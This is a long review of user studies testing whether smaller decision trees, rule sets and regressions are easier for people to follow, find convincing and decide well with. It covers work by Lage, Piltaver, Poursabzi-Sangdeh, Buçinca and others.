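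Kohler and colleagues use two measures that correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability. The time a computer needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. Unlike a leaf count, these measures can be used to compare a tree with a formula. To keep the comparison fair, they first "unfold" every policy into a plain Python program that performs its operations one after another. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same even when their parameter counts differed greatly, because software libraries hide the difference.

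No person read any of the policies, so the case for the measures rests on how well they agree with other evidence. Trees scored as more interpretable than neural networks on computing time, which agrees with the user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite. Neural networks could score as more interpretable on size than trees with a similar number of parameters, which Kohler and colleagues connect to Lipton's remark about compact networks and very deep trees. But if one measure favours trees and the other can favour networks, it's hard to see what finding about people would have counted against the method. One of the works they cite as user studies, by Alex Freitas (2014), is a position paper, according to its title.

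Their other check used software that proves properties of neural networks, for example that a lander close to the ground will never accelerate downwards. The software took longer on networks that scored worse on the two measures. This is useful to anyone who needs such proofs, but it only relates one computational demand to another.

Size in bytes can penalise changes that help the reader. Kohler and colleagues print an example of an unfolded policy that drives a car up a hill, with its two inputs named `s[0]` and `s[1]`. Renaming them `position` and `velocity` would make the program easier to understand but also larger. None of this shows that the measures are wrong. Computing time may well track human effort, and timing people on a few dozen of the 40,000 policies could test this.

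### What does size leave out?

Fürnkranz and colleagues separate three aspects of interpretability.

- *Syntactic* interpretability is whether a person can follow the model and apply it. They measure it by how many mistakes people make when they apply the model to new cases.
- *Epistemic* interpretability is whether the model fits what the person knows about the subject. A model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but doesn't fit anything we know about weather.
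- *Pragmatic* interpretability is whether the model serves the person's purpose. The rule that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is clear and consistent with experience, but it's an unsatisfying explanation of a forecast.

Size bears most directly on syntactic interpretability, since a shorter rule leaves fewer places to make a mistake. It has much less to do with the other two. Swapping "approve" and "refuse" on every leaf of the loan tree would make it approve well-paid applicants with large debts and refuse those with small ones. Any loan officer would object, but all nine size measures would stay the same. A single-leaf tree that refuses everyone takes no effort to apply and scores better on almost any size measure.

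A longer rule can also serve some purposes better. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that knowing an elephant has a trunk is enough to recognise it among other animals. Someone who wants to know what elephants are like also needs to know about their size, skin, ears and tusks. Similarly, a bank that wants to describe a group of customers may need more conditions than it needs to distinguish them from everyone else.

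The syntactic aspect still matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues treat it as a prerequisite for the other two, since people can't check a rule against their knowledge until they understand it. So there is a strong case for shrinking a tree that people cannot follow at all, but a much weaker one for shrinking a tree they can already follow.

Researchers have made similar complaints for decades. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani, who wrote in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only factor. They count a 2011 experiment among the first to test the claim. Later experiments have measured speed, accuracy and which explanations people prefer. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite Freitas for several drawbacks of using size as the single measure of interpretability, so his paper is an odd source for Kohler and colleagues to rely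 on. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) cited several surveys in which simple complexity measures corresponded poorly to how comprehensible trees were, and noted that most algorithms for learning comprehensible classifiers still used size to guide the search.

### How often do researchers ask people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how often researchers test explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts in the research database Scopus for phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". Excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English left 18,254 papers. They then kept only those that also mentioned people in connection with an evaluation, and three team members scored each of the remaining 253.

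| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the explanations with people | 128 |
| Did not | 109 |
| Off topic | 16 |

Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, the figure the title is based on. This is almost certainly too low, because the second search required "human" or "user" to come just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It would miss an abstract that mentions only "a user study with 40 participants". Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%.

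Nauta and colleagues found a much higher figure, with about one in five of the papers they analysed including a study with users. They collected 606 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and analysed the 312 that introduced an explanation method. One in three of these offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. Their user-study figure is the better estimate for papers that propose a method, because it doesn't depend on the wording of an abstract and leaves out papers that merely mention explainability. However, it covers only selective venues and stops in 2020.

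Suh and colleagues also looked at why papers had no human evaluation. Many papers implied, and some stated outright, that their method was "intuitively obvious" because its explanations were concise or in natural language. Suh and colleagues consider conciseness a reasonable place to start, but not a substitute for testing.

The tests researchers do run are often weak. Of the 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many asked little more than whether people found the method explainable. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of 121 user studies, found that 81 had fewer than 100 participants. Only 34 reported how much participants knew about AI, and 57 reported how much they knew about the system's subject. If experts can group conditions that a novice has to read one by one, an analyst needs this information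 to tell whose limit a study measured.

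## Do people use smaller models faster and more accurately?

The most direct way to test whether size matters is to give people models of different sizes, ask them to work out the outputs, and record their speed and accuracy. This tests what Fürnkranz and colleagues call syntactic interpretability.

### Tables and trees

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, gave business students credit-scoring models in three formats that none of them had used before. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With larger models they answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently, according to the summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver and colleagues, 2014).

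Students were also faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules. They did best with tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. An analyst could write the loan tree as such a table, with one row for each of its five leaves. The size would still be five, so the leaf count would not reflect a change that might well help the reader.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues used only trees and varied their shape. The 69 respondents were researchers, staff and students at two institutions in Slovenia and Croatia, and 52 answered all 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers.

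| Task | What respondents had to do | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal from a table of its features | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class, such as being flightless for a bird | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

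The most important factor was question depth, which Piltaver and colleagues define as the depth of the deepest leaf a reader has to reach to answer the question. In the classification task, they compared questions of different depths while holding the number of leaves and branches per node fixed. Deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and respondents rated them as harder in 16, but accuracy did not change. Extra leaves also slowed respondents down, except on trivially shallow questions.

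We would expect this if readers follow a single path and ignore the rest of the tree. An applicant who earns more than 40k needs only two tests in the loan tree, and would still need only two if the other half of the tree had fifty leaves. Upadhya and Cohen cite the study for the importance of depth, but it supports them with a qualification, since what mattered most was how far down the tree a reader had to go to answer the question, rather than the depth of the whole tree. Piltaver and colleagues propose a weighted sum of leaf depths as a better measure. This is close to the average path length that Wu and colleagues penalised when training their networks.

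Differences between readers were often larger on the harder tasks. Respondents with a doctorate in data mining got 99% of the classification questions right, and the students made about three times as many errors but still answered most questions correctly. On the discovery task, the experts scored 89% and the students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys with only students may give biased results, which is a reason for caution about the 2011 experiment. Their choice of subject also has a drawback, because someone who knows that a few birds can't fly could guess the answer to a discovery question without reading the tree.

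### Counting operations

Leaf count and depth apply only to trees. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) wanted a measure that would also work for other models, so they counted the operations a computer performs to produce one output. For a tree, this count is the path length on a different scale, because their software counts three operations at each test and two at the leaf. A case that goes through five tests takes 17 operations, and one that goes through ten takes 32.

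Researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full attempt. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (which computes a probability from a weighted sum of the inputs) and a neural network with three hidden nodes. The data were synthetic, so no one had prior knowledge that could help. For each model, participants first computed the output for a given input, then answered a "what if" question about the output after a small change to one of the numbers. Both tasks had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

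| Model | Correct output | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Even the tree was hard for many of these participants. If everyone who could not follow it guessed, a score of 77% would mean only about 54% worked out the answer.

Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and be less accurate when a model required more operations. Times did increase with the number of operations, and some participants needed more than half an hour for the neural network. Accuracy clearly declined within the decision trees but showed no clear trend within the logistic regressions or neural networks, although the abstract states the result without this restriction. The neural networks also needed more operations than any of the logistic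 regressions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the model type.

### What should an alien eat?

Size may be one of several properties that slow readers down. A team based mainly at Harvard compared size with other properties, using rules about imaginary aliens, whose tastes no participant could know in advance. The rules formed a decision set, a collection of if-then rules in which each line links conditions to recommended outputs. The experimenters wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one property at a time.

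One of these properties was the number of cognitive chunks. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that defining new chunks may limit how much a person has to process at once. In the experiments, a chunk was a combination of conditions that could recur in the rules, either under a name or spelled out each time. Here is a simplified example.

```
Named:    coughing or checking the news → windy
          weekend and windy → fruit and grains

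Unnamed:  weekend and (coughing or checking the news) → fruit and grains
```

In a 2018 workshop paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues report three experiments with such rules. They recruited 150 people for each experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

- In the experiment on size, the rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each output.
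- In the experiment on chunks, it had four main lines and 1, 3 or 5 chunks, either named or unnamed.
- In the experiment on repetition, the conditions relevant to the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

Each participant took part in one experiment and answered three kinds of question. For simulation questions, they identified foods that would satisfy the alien. For verification questions, they judged whether a given meal would satisfy it. For counterfactual questions, they judged whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

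Each extra line added about 1.0 second to response time (p = 0.003), and each extra chunk added about 5.9 seconds (p < 0.0001). The number of lines had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.84).

The extra second per line, with a p-value of 0.003, is not statistically significant by the standard Lage and colleagues set, though the effect of chunks easily is. They ran 33 tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 one would expect one or two to come out significant by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives a cutoff of about 0.0015. The correction is strict, however, so missing the cutoff doesn't show that extra lines have no effect on response time.

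*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a fuller conference paper, adds a second domain in which the rules recommend medicines for the aliens. The recipe figures are the same as in the workshop paper, so only the clinical results are new evidence. Using two domains brings the number of tests to 66 and lowers the significance cutoff to about 0.00076. The table gives the estimated change in response time, with effects that pass this cutoff in bold.

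| Change | Recipes | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s (p = 0.003) | **+1.2 s (p < 0.0001)** |
| One more output term | +1.6 s (p = 0.04) | **+2.4 s (p < 0.0001)** |
| One more chunk | **+5.9 s (p < 0.0001)** | **+6.0 s (p < 0.0001)** |
| Chunks unnamed instead of named | **−7.9 s (p = 0.0005)** | **−13.0 s (p < 0.0001)** |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s (p = 0.46) | +1.9 s (p = 0.25) |

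The effects of lines and output terms are statistically significant only in the clinical domain. The text of the conference paper mistakenly names the recipe domain instead. The exact p-values in the 2019 technical report behind the paper show that this is an error, since a cutoff of 0.00076 gives 21 significant factors, the same number that Lage and colleagues report. The clinical result makes it much more likely that the similar estimate for recipes reflects a real effect.

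Lage and colleagues rank chunks above model size, and model size above repeated terms. They note that researchers have worked to reduce overlap between rules, which amounts to penalising repetition. They suggest paying more attention to length and to how rules introduce new concepts.

This ranking may not generalise, for two reasons. First, it compares different units over arbitrary ranges. With the recipes, going from 2 lines to 10 added about 8 seconds, and going from 1 chunk to 5 added about 24. Size might have had the larger effect if the explanations had run to 30 lines. Second, participants had to use every chunk to reach the answer, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions to prevent skimming. But they could still skip many of the extra lines, especially as the display showed all the conditions in blue.

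An earlier set of experiments by the same group gave less consistent results. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people for the same two domains but asked only verification questions. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds in the recipe domain and 3.3 seconds in the clinical domain, about three times the later estimates. In the clinical domain, going from 2 lines to 10 added about 26 seconds, compared with 18 for going from 1 chunk to 5, which reverses the ranking. Repetition also had a significant effect in the recipe domain, adding 2.4 seconds each time. A chunk still added more time than a line in both domains, but the time added by either seems to depend a great deal on the rules and the question.

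### Why did naming chunks slow people down?

In both groups of experiments, participants were slower when the rules named the chunks. The experimenters had expected names to make them faster by splitting long lines into shorter ones. Narayanan and colleagues point out that every named chunk adds a line, but this can account for only part of the delay. In the later experiments, naming added three lines on average, which would take about 3 seconds at the rate estimated for recipes, while the full delay was 7.9 seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that named chunks may also make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather resolve a question in one long line than in two short ones.

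The names also meant nothing to the participants, whereas Miller's chunks are familiar groups, such as the three agencies in the letters CIAFBINSA. Participants had no existing concept of an alien for whom coughing means that it's windy, so they had to learn each definition and then look it up again. Each named chunk appeared only twice, apart from its definition, so they had little chance to benefit from learning it.

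A name like "reliable borrower" might well help a loan officer. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues, who found that intermediate concepts people recognise can sometimes speed up simulation, and they recommend testing whether familiarity or more frequent use changes the result. The alien experiments are therefore a good reason not to invent names automatically to make rules look shorter, but they don't show that an analyst should avoid names the reader already uses.

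### Slower but equally accurate

In these studies, people usually took longer to use larger models, but size affected accuracy less consistently. Accuracy fell with size for the students in Huysmans and colleagues' study and for the trees in Slack and colleagues' experiment. It stayed level at nearly 98% in Piltaver and colleagues' classification task. Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of lines increased in both domains, though only the clinical result passed their correction. In the clinical domain, accuracy also rose with the number of chunks (p = 0.0004), even though more chunks made people slower.

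These results are compatible, because a person who finds a task harder can either take longer or make more mistakes. Lage and colleagues told participants that accuracy came first and set no deadline, so a careful participant given ten lines would read for longer. They think this is why the effects showed up in response time. Very easy questions can also differ only in response time, since everyone gets them right. A harder task may also make some people more careful, which is how Narayanan and colleagues explain the possible benefit of extra chunks.

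Longer rule sets would probably lead to more mistakes under a deadline. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that participants under time pressure preferred to guess rather than risk giving no answer. A clerk with two minutes for each loan file might therefore make more mistakes with a longer rule set, even if an auditor with no time limit would not.

Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of their 900 recruits in the analysis. This removed people who were rushing through for the money, but also some who found the rules hard and were most likely to make more mistakes as the rules got longer. The response times cover only correct answers, so they leave out the time people spent on long rule sets that they got wrong.

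A p-value of 0.84 doesn't show that length has no effect on accuracy. For a participant who gets 90% of the questions right with two lines, the estimate for recipes and its p-value are consistent with accuracy anywhere from roughly 85% to 94% with ten lines, even if one treats all the answers as independent. Accuracy was lower with more output terms in both domains, but neither result passes the correction (p = 0.01 and p = 0.08).

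The kind of question made a much clearer difference than the size of the model. In the recipe experiment on size, counterfactual questions took 13.7 seconds longer than simulation questions, which is more than the time added by going from 2 lines to 10. People also answered them less accurately. The estimate implies that someone who gets 95% of simulation questions right would get about 78% of counterfactual ones right.

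### Following a model is not the same as understanding it

Lage and colleagues found the same broad pattern for simulation, verification and counterfactual questions, and suggest that future studies could save money by using only simulation. But participants can answer all three kinds of question by following the rules mechanically, so the similar results are weak evidence about tasks that require something else, such as noticing that a rule is wrong. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to connect these exercises to real work, such as finding errors and deciding whether to trust a model.

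In Slack and colleagues' experiment, participants used a worksheet that led them through each of the neural network's multiplications, and 60% got the right output, significantly better than guessing. For the "what if" question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them, and 54% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. At least some participants could therefore carry out the steps without being able to tell what a small change would do. With the tree, participants did equally well on both questions.

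Because the experiments used imaginary aliens and synthetic data, participants also could not draw on experience to question the rules, as the physician did with Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree. The tree was useful because it allowed that kind of understanding. The experimenters had good reason to exclude outside knowledge, which would have made the effect of size harder to measure, but their results therefore concern only how quickly and reliably people can apply a model.

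### From seconds to a size penalty

An analyst could use these results to set the penalty $\lambda$, but only roughly. With the recipe rules, cutting a rule set from ten lines to five would save about 5 seconds per question at Lage and colleagues' rate and about 19 seconds at Narayanan and colleagues'. A bank that checks a thousand decisions would save between 1.4 and 5.3 hours of work, which it could weigh against the loss of fidelity.

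The estimates also cover only small models. Piltaver and colleagues stopped at 11 leaves, which they don't consider a drawback because people rarely use large trees in practice. Lage and colleagues stopped at ten lines. Researchers often propose larger surrogates, such as Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations, but only their neural networks were that large. The regressions for the alien rules also assume that each extra line has the same effect, so they can't show a point at which readers suddenly lose track.

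Lage and colleagues started from two conflicting findings. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found longer models harder to simulate, while Allahyari and Lavesson had found that larger models could be more interpretable. The results from Lage and colleagues and the other studies support the view that size usually slows readers down, but not that smaller models generally lead to fewer mistakes. An analyst may help readers more by shortening the paths most cases take, choosing a better format or removing an unfamiliar concept than by deleting another leaf.

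## Do people find shorter explanations more convincing, and decide better with them?

A reader who can apply a model quickly may still not believe it, or may make poor decisions with it. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, whether or not it is correct. People who have to choose between a shorter and a longer explanation often pick the longer one, so plausibility is not a clear reason to prefer small surrogates where size hardly affects accuracy. There is less evidence on how size affects decisions, and it gives small models only limited support.

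### Which rule is more plausible?

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The two rules in a pair applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the longer rule classified a mushroom as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print, while the shorter rule did so if it smelled of anise. Other pairs concerned the quality of living in cities, traffic accidents by country and film ratings. The researchers wanted topics that participants could understand without being able to tell whether a rule was true.

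They collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules and compared the strength of each preference with the difference in length using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. A positive value here means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Kendall's τ | τ after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) | 0.28 (p < 0.001) |
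| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 (p = 0.002) | −0.03 (p = 0.62) |
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (p = 0.23) | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (p = 0.84) | – |

People preferred longer rules for two of the four subjects and shorter rules for none. The strongest effect, for mushrooms, comes from only ten pairs of rules. The p-value was calculated as if the 250 judgments were separate evidence, but repeated judgments of the same ten pairs can't establish that the preference extends to other rules about mushrooms.

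Some participants may have misread "and". If someone invites friends and colleagues to a party, the guests needn't be both. A participant who reads "European Union members and imperial free cities" this way will think the extra condition makes the rule apply to more places, when it actually applies to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore gave a second group extra test questions, in which one of the rules had mutually exclusive conditions and so could never apply. Among the people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and was weaker for mushrooms.

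The check also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules, so the second group may have been more careful. The drop from 0.37 to 0.28 for mushrooms is small enough to be due to chance.

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, participants read about Linda, a former student activist, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The comparison with rules is imperfect, because an extra condition limits the cases a rule applies to, whereas an extra detail about Linda can't make a claim about her more probable. If every foul-smelling mushroom is poisonous, then so is every foul-smelling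 mushroom with a white stalk. Someone who expects a rule with more conditions to have fewer exceptions isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Participants made a clearer error when they also saw how well each rule fitted the data. For the film rules, a third group saw how many films each rule matched and the share of those films for which it was right. They preferred rules with a higher share (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001), but the number of films made no significant difference (τ = −0.08, p = 0.36). One rule, which rated English-language films as bad, was right for 52% of 995 films. A longer version that covered only films from 2010 was right for 53% of 55 films. The standard error of the 53% figure is almost seven percentage points, so the longer rule's advantage is meaningless. Longer rules tend to fit the data better and cover fewer cases, so showing readers both numbers could push them towards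 longer rules even when the better fit is based on too few cases to be reliable.

### How much detail do readers want?

Readers may want more detail on subjects they know. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare trees and rule sets of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand for a data set on labour, and smaller models easier to understand for one on contact lenses. The researchers had expected them to be familiar with labour but not with contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that the extra steps and attributes may have helped students who already knew the subject. But with only two data sets, some other difference between them could explain the result.

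Experts can also find a rule too short. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Igor Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree for this reason. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which gave every attribute a weight and separated those for a diagnosis from those against it. A doctor who knows half a dozen typical signs of a disease might well distrust a rule that mentions only one. Gamberger and Lavrač later kept the short rules but listed "supporting factors" beside them, which are attributes that differ strongly between the classes but that the rule doesn't need. Medical experts found the rules more plausible this way. An analyst could list such factors beside a surrogate's rules without changing its leaf count.

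Consumers may also prefer a moderate amount of detail. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations that mentioned three features with ones that mentioned six. In the first study, 216 people chose between explanations of why a fictional customer had seen an advertisement or been refused a loan. They preferred six features in both cases. Under the standard logit model for such data, the estimates imply that an average respondent would pick the longer of two otherwise equivalent explanations about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans.

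A second study, with 960 people, covered approved and refused loans for either a laptop or a home. Respondents again preferred explanations with six features, except for refused laptop loans, where the difference was not significant. Ramon and colleagues expect preferences to turn against longer explanations at some point, but they did not test more than six features. They also asked respondents to imagine what someone else would prefer, and did not check whether respondents understood the longer explanations any better.

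The kind of detail seems to matter too. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with a system that draws logical conclusions from reports, for example that a ship is fishing illegally. Its full chain of reasoning is too long for most users, so they wrote three rules that each remove one type of information. They asked 123 online participants and five industry experts to judge the resulting explanations.

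Participants generally preferred the more complex explanations, but only after Blom and colleagues had removed the low-level logical steps. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or unnecessary background, and the experts did not need the background. Satisfaction depended on whether the causes fitted together into a coherent account. Shortening a rule could therefore make it less satisfying if the deleted condition connects the others.

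Earlier psychological research, which Blom and colleagues review, also found mixed preferences. Tania Lombrozo's participants generally favoured simpler explanations of alien diseases, but chose more complex ones when they learned that these were more probable. Zemla and colleagues took explanations from sources such as Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and found that people gave higher ratings to those with more causal mechanisms. Lim and Oppenheimer found that people wanted complex explanations for complex events. An analyst therefore can't assume that people will prefer a shorter explanation, although in some settings they do.

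### Why preference is a poor target

People can like an explanation for reasons unrelated to its quality. In experiments by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, which Blom and colleagues also describe, people preferred more detailed explanations even when they considered the details causally irrelevant. An analyst who responds to these findings by optimising for the surrogate people like best, instead of for size, may therefore not get better explanations.

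Extra length can also make people overconfident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects, and others were trivia. In the experiments that varied length, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths, with three levels of expressed confidence.

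Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The model chose each answer before writing the explanation, so a longer explanation could not have improved the answer. The three models answered between 50% and 63% of the selected questions correctly, so greater confidence could often be misplaced. Participants judged the model's accuracy better when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence.

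These explanations were paragraphs of text, and a longer paragraph is not the same as a deeper tree. The models are also old. But the result shows how length can persuade people without giving them better grounds for belief. A system trained on people's ratings of its explanations could learn to write longer explanations without giving better answers.

A surrogate can even increase people's trust in a model by hiding the model's fault. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants saw either misleading explanations of a biased model or truthful ones that revealed the bias. The misleading explanations made participants almost ten times more likely to trust the model. An analyst who chose between the explanations by asking participants whether they trusted the model would have picked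 the misleading ones.

### Learning from a deeper tree

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, measured both what people thought of surrogate trees and how well people performed a task with them. They told 57 psychology students that an AI could identify a wine's region of origin almost perfectly from seven chemical and visual properties. The students had to learn to do the same. Some had a surrogate tree of depth 1, 2 or 3 on the screen, and a control group had no tree. Everyone first classified 60 wines with feedback on each answer, then 60 without feedback. The students with trees then did a final round with neither the tree nor feedback.

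Students with a tree classified the wines much more accurately than the control group, but the depth of the tree made almost no difference to their accuracy. Decisions took roughly three times as long with the depth-3 tree as with the depth-1 tree, yet students with deeper trees reported understanding the AI better and trusting it more. An analyst's choice among these trees would therefore depend on whether they went by speed or by the students' ratings.

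The ratings support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that deeper trees make the AI more interpretable, but the accuracy results don't. Students did so well with every tree that a deeper one could improve accuracy only a little, and with only about 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Accuracy fell once students could no longer see the tree, so some of their earlier success came from reading it rather than from having learned the task.

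Deeper trees may also have partly deserved their higher ratings. Students rated how complete, detailed and accurate the tree's explanation of the AI was, and a deeper tree can reproduce a black box more closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students who had worked hard to use a tree may have wanted to believe it was trustworthy. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the trees' depth and fidelity changed together.

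People generally trusted the AI less when shown a tree of depth 1 or 2 than when shown no tree. A very small surrogate may therefore make people less willing to trust a good model, perhaps because they doubt that an accurate system relies on one or two tests.

### Two features or eight

Researchers have to change what people see without changing what the model predicts if they want to separate size from fidelity. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients (the "clear" conditions),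 while others saw only its inputs and predictions (the "black-box" conditions). Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the rounded predictions were the same in every condition for all but one apartment.

For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If $m$ is the model's prediction, $u_m$ the participant's guess at it, $u_a$ the participant's own estimate and $a$ the actual price, the main measures are:

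- simulation error, $|m-u_m|$, which is small if the participant can work out what the model will do
- deviation, $|m-u_a|$, which is small if the participant follows the model
- prediction error, $|a-u_a|$, which is small if the participant's final estimate is good.

Participants who saw the clear two-feature model had the lowest simulation error (p < 0.001), which agrees with the experiments in which people worked through rules and trees by hand. But they did not follow the model any more closely than participants with the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following it more would have helped them, because the model's predictions were better on average than their own. Both results held in a second experiment with apartment prices more typical of the United States.

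The null result on deviation doesn't rule out a difference smaller than $50,000, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. They therefore tried another measure in a third experiment. Participants estimated each price before and after seeing the model's prediction, and the experimenters calculated how far the estimate moved towards the prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway, which gives a score of 0.5. The experimenters again found no meaningful difference between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box.

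That comparison changes both the number of features and whether people can see the coefficients. Size seems to matter more when the coefficients are visible. Participants who saw all eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model's output than any other group, including people who saw no coefficients. They also followed the model less and made worse final estimates than the other groups combined (p = 0.007 for the estimates in the first experiment). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, which makes them weaker evidence, but the same pattern appeared in the first two experiments. This is the best evidence here that a smaller explanation leads to better decisions. However, it compares two visible coefficients with eight, so it doesn't show whether cutting a tree from eight leaves to six would help.

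### Noticing when the model is wrong

One apartment in the experiments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 and made the predicted price far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than participants who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though understanding how the model works might be expected to help people spot the error. The second experiment gave the same result.

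People who used the clear two-feature model were the best at predicting its output but no better at noticing its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the strange combination of rooms. In the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, those in the clear conditions corrected the mistakes better. In the fourth, the disadvantage of the clear models essentially disappeared when participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments. Flagging unusual cases may therefore help people catch errors better than removing more features would.

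Participants with a model made better estimates than participants without one for ordinary apartments, but worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The model's prediction for that apartment was also much too high, and participants probably moved their estimates towards it. A bank that tested its surrogate only on typical applications would therefore miss the cases in which its staff most need to disagree with the black box.

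### Can easier tests predict decisions?

Most of the speed and accuracy experiments by Lage and colleagues and others asked people to work out a model's output. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision people will actually have to make. They tested whether results from proxy tasks carry over to such decisions, using a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

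In the proxy task, 183 participants predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either type of explanation, and 62% preferred the example plates. In a separate experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and participants trusted the AI more when it gave these. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the example plates and only 48% with the lists (p = 0.01).

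Neither test predicted which explanation would help people catch errors. The proxy task showed no difference in performance, and people preferred the explanation that helped them less. The reversal in preferences is stronger evidence that the two tasks differ than the comparison of accuracy, which is less direct because predicting a faulty AI and correcting it are different skills. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

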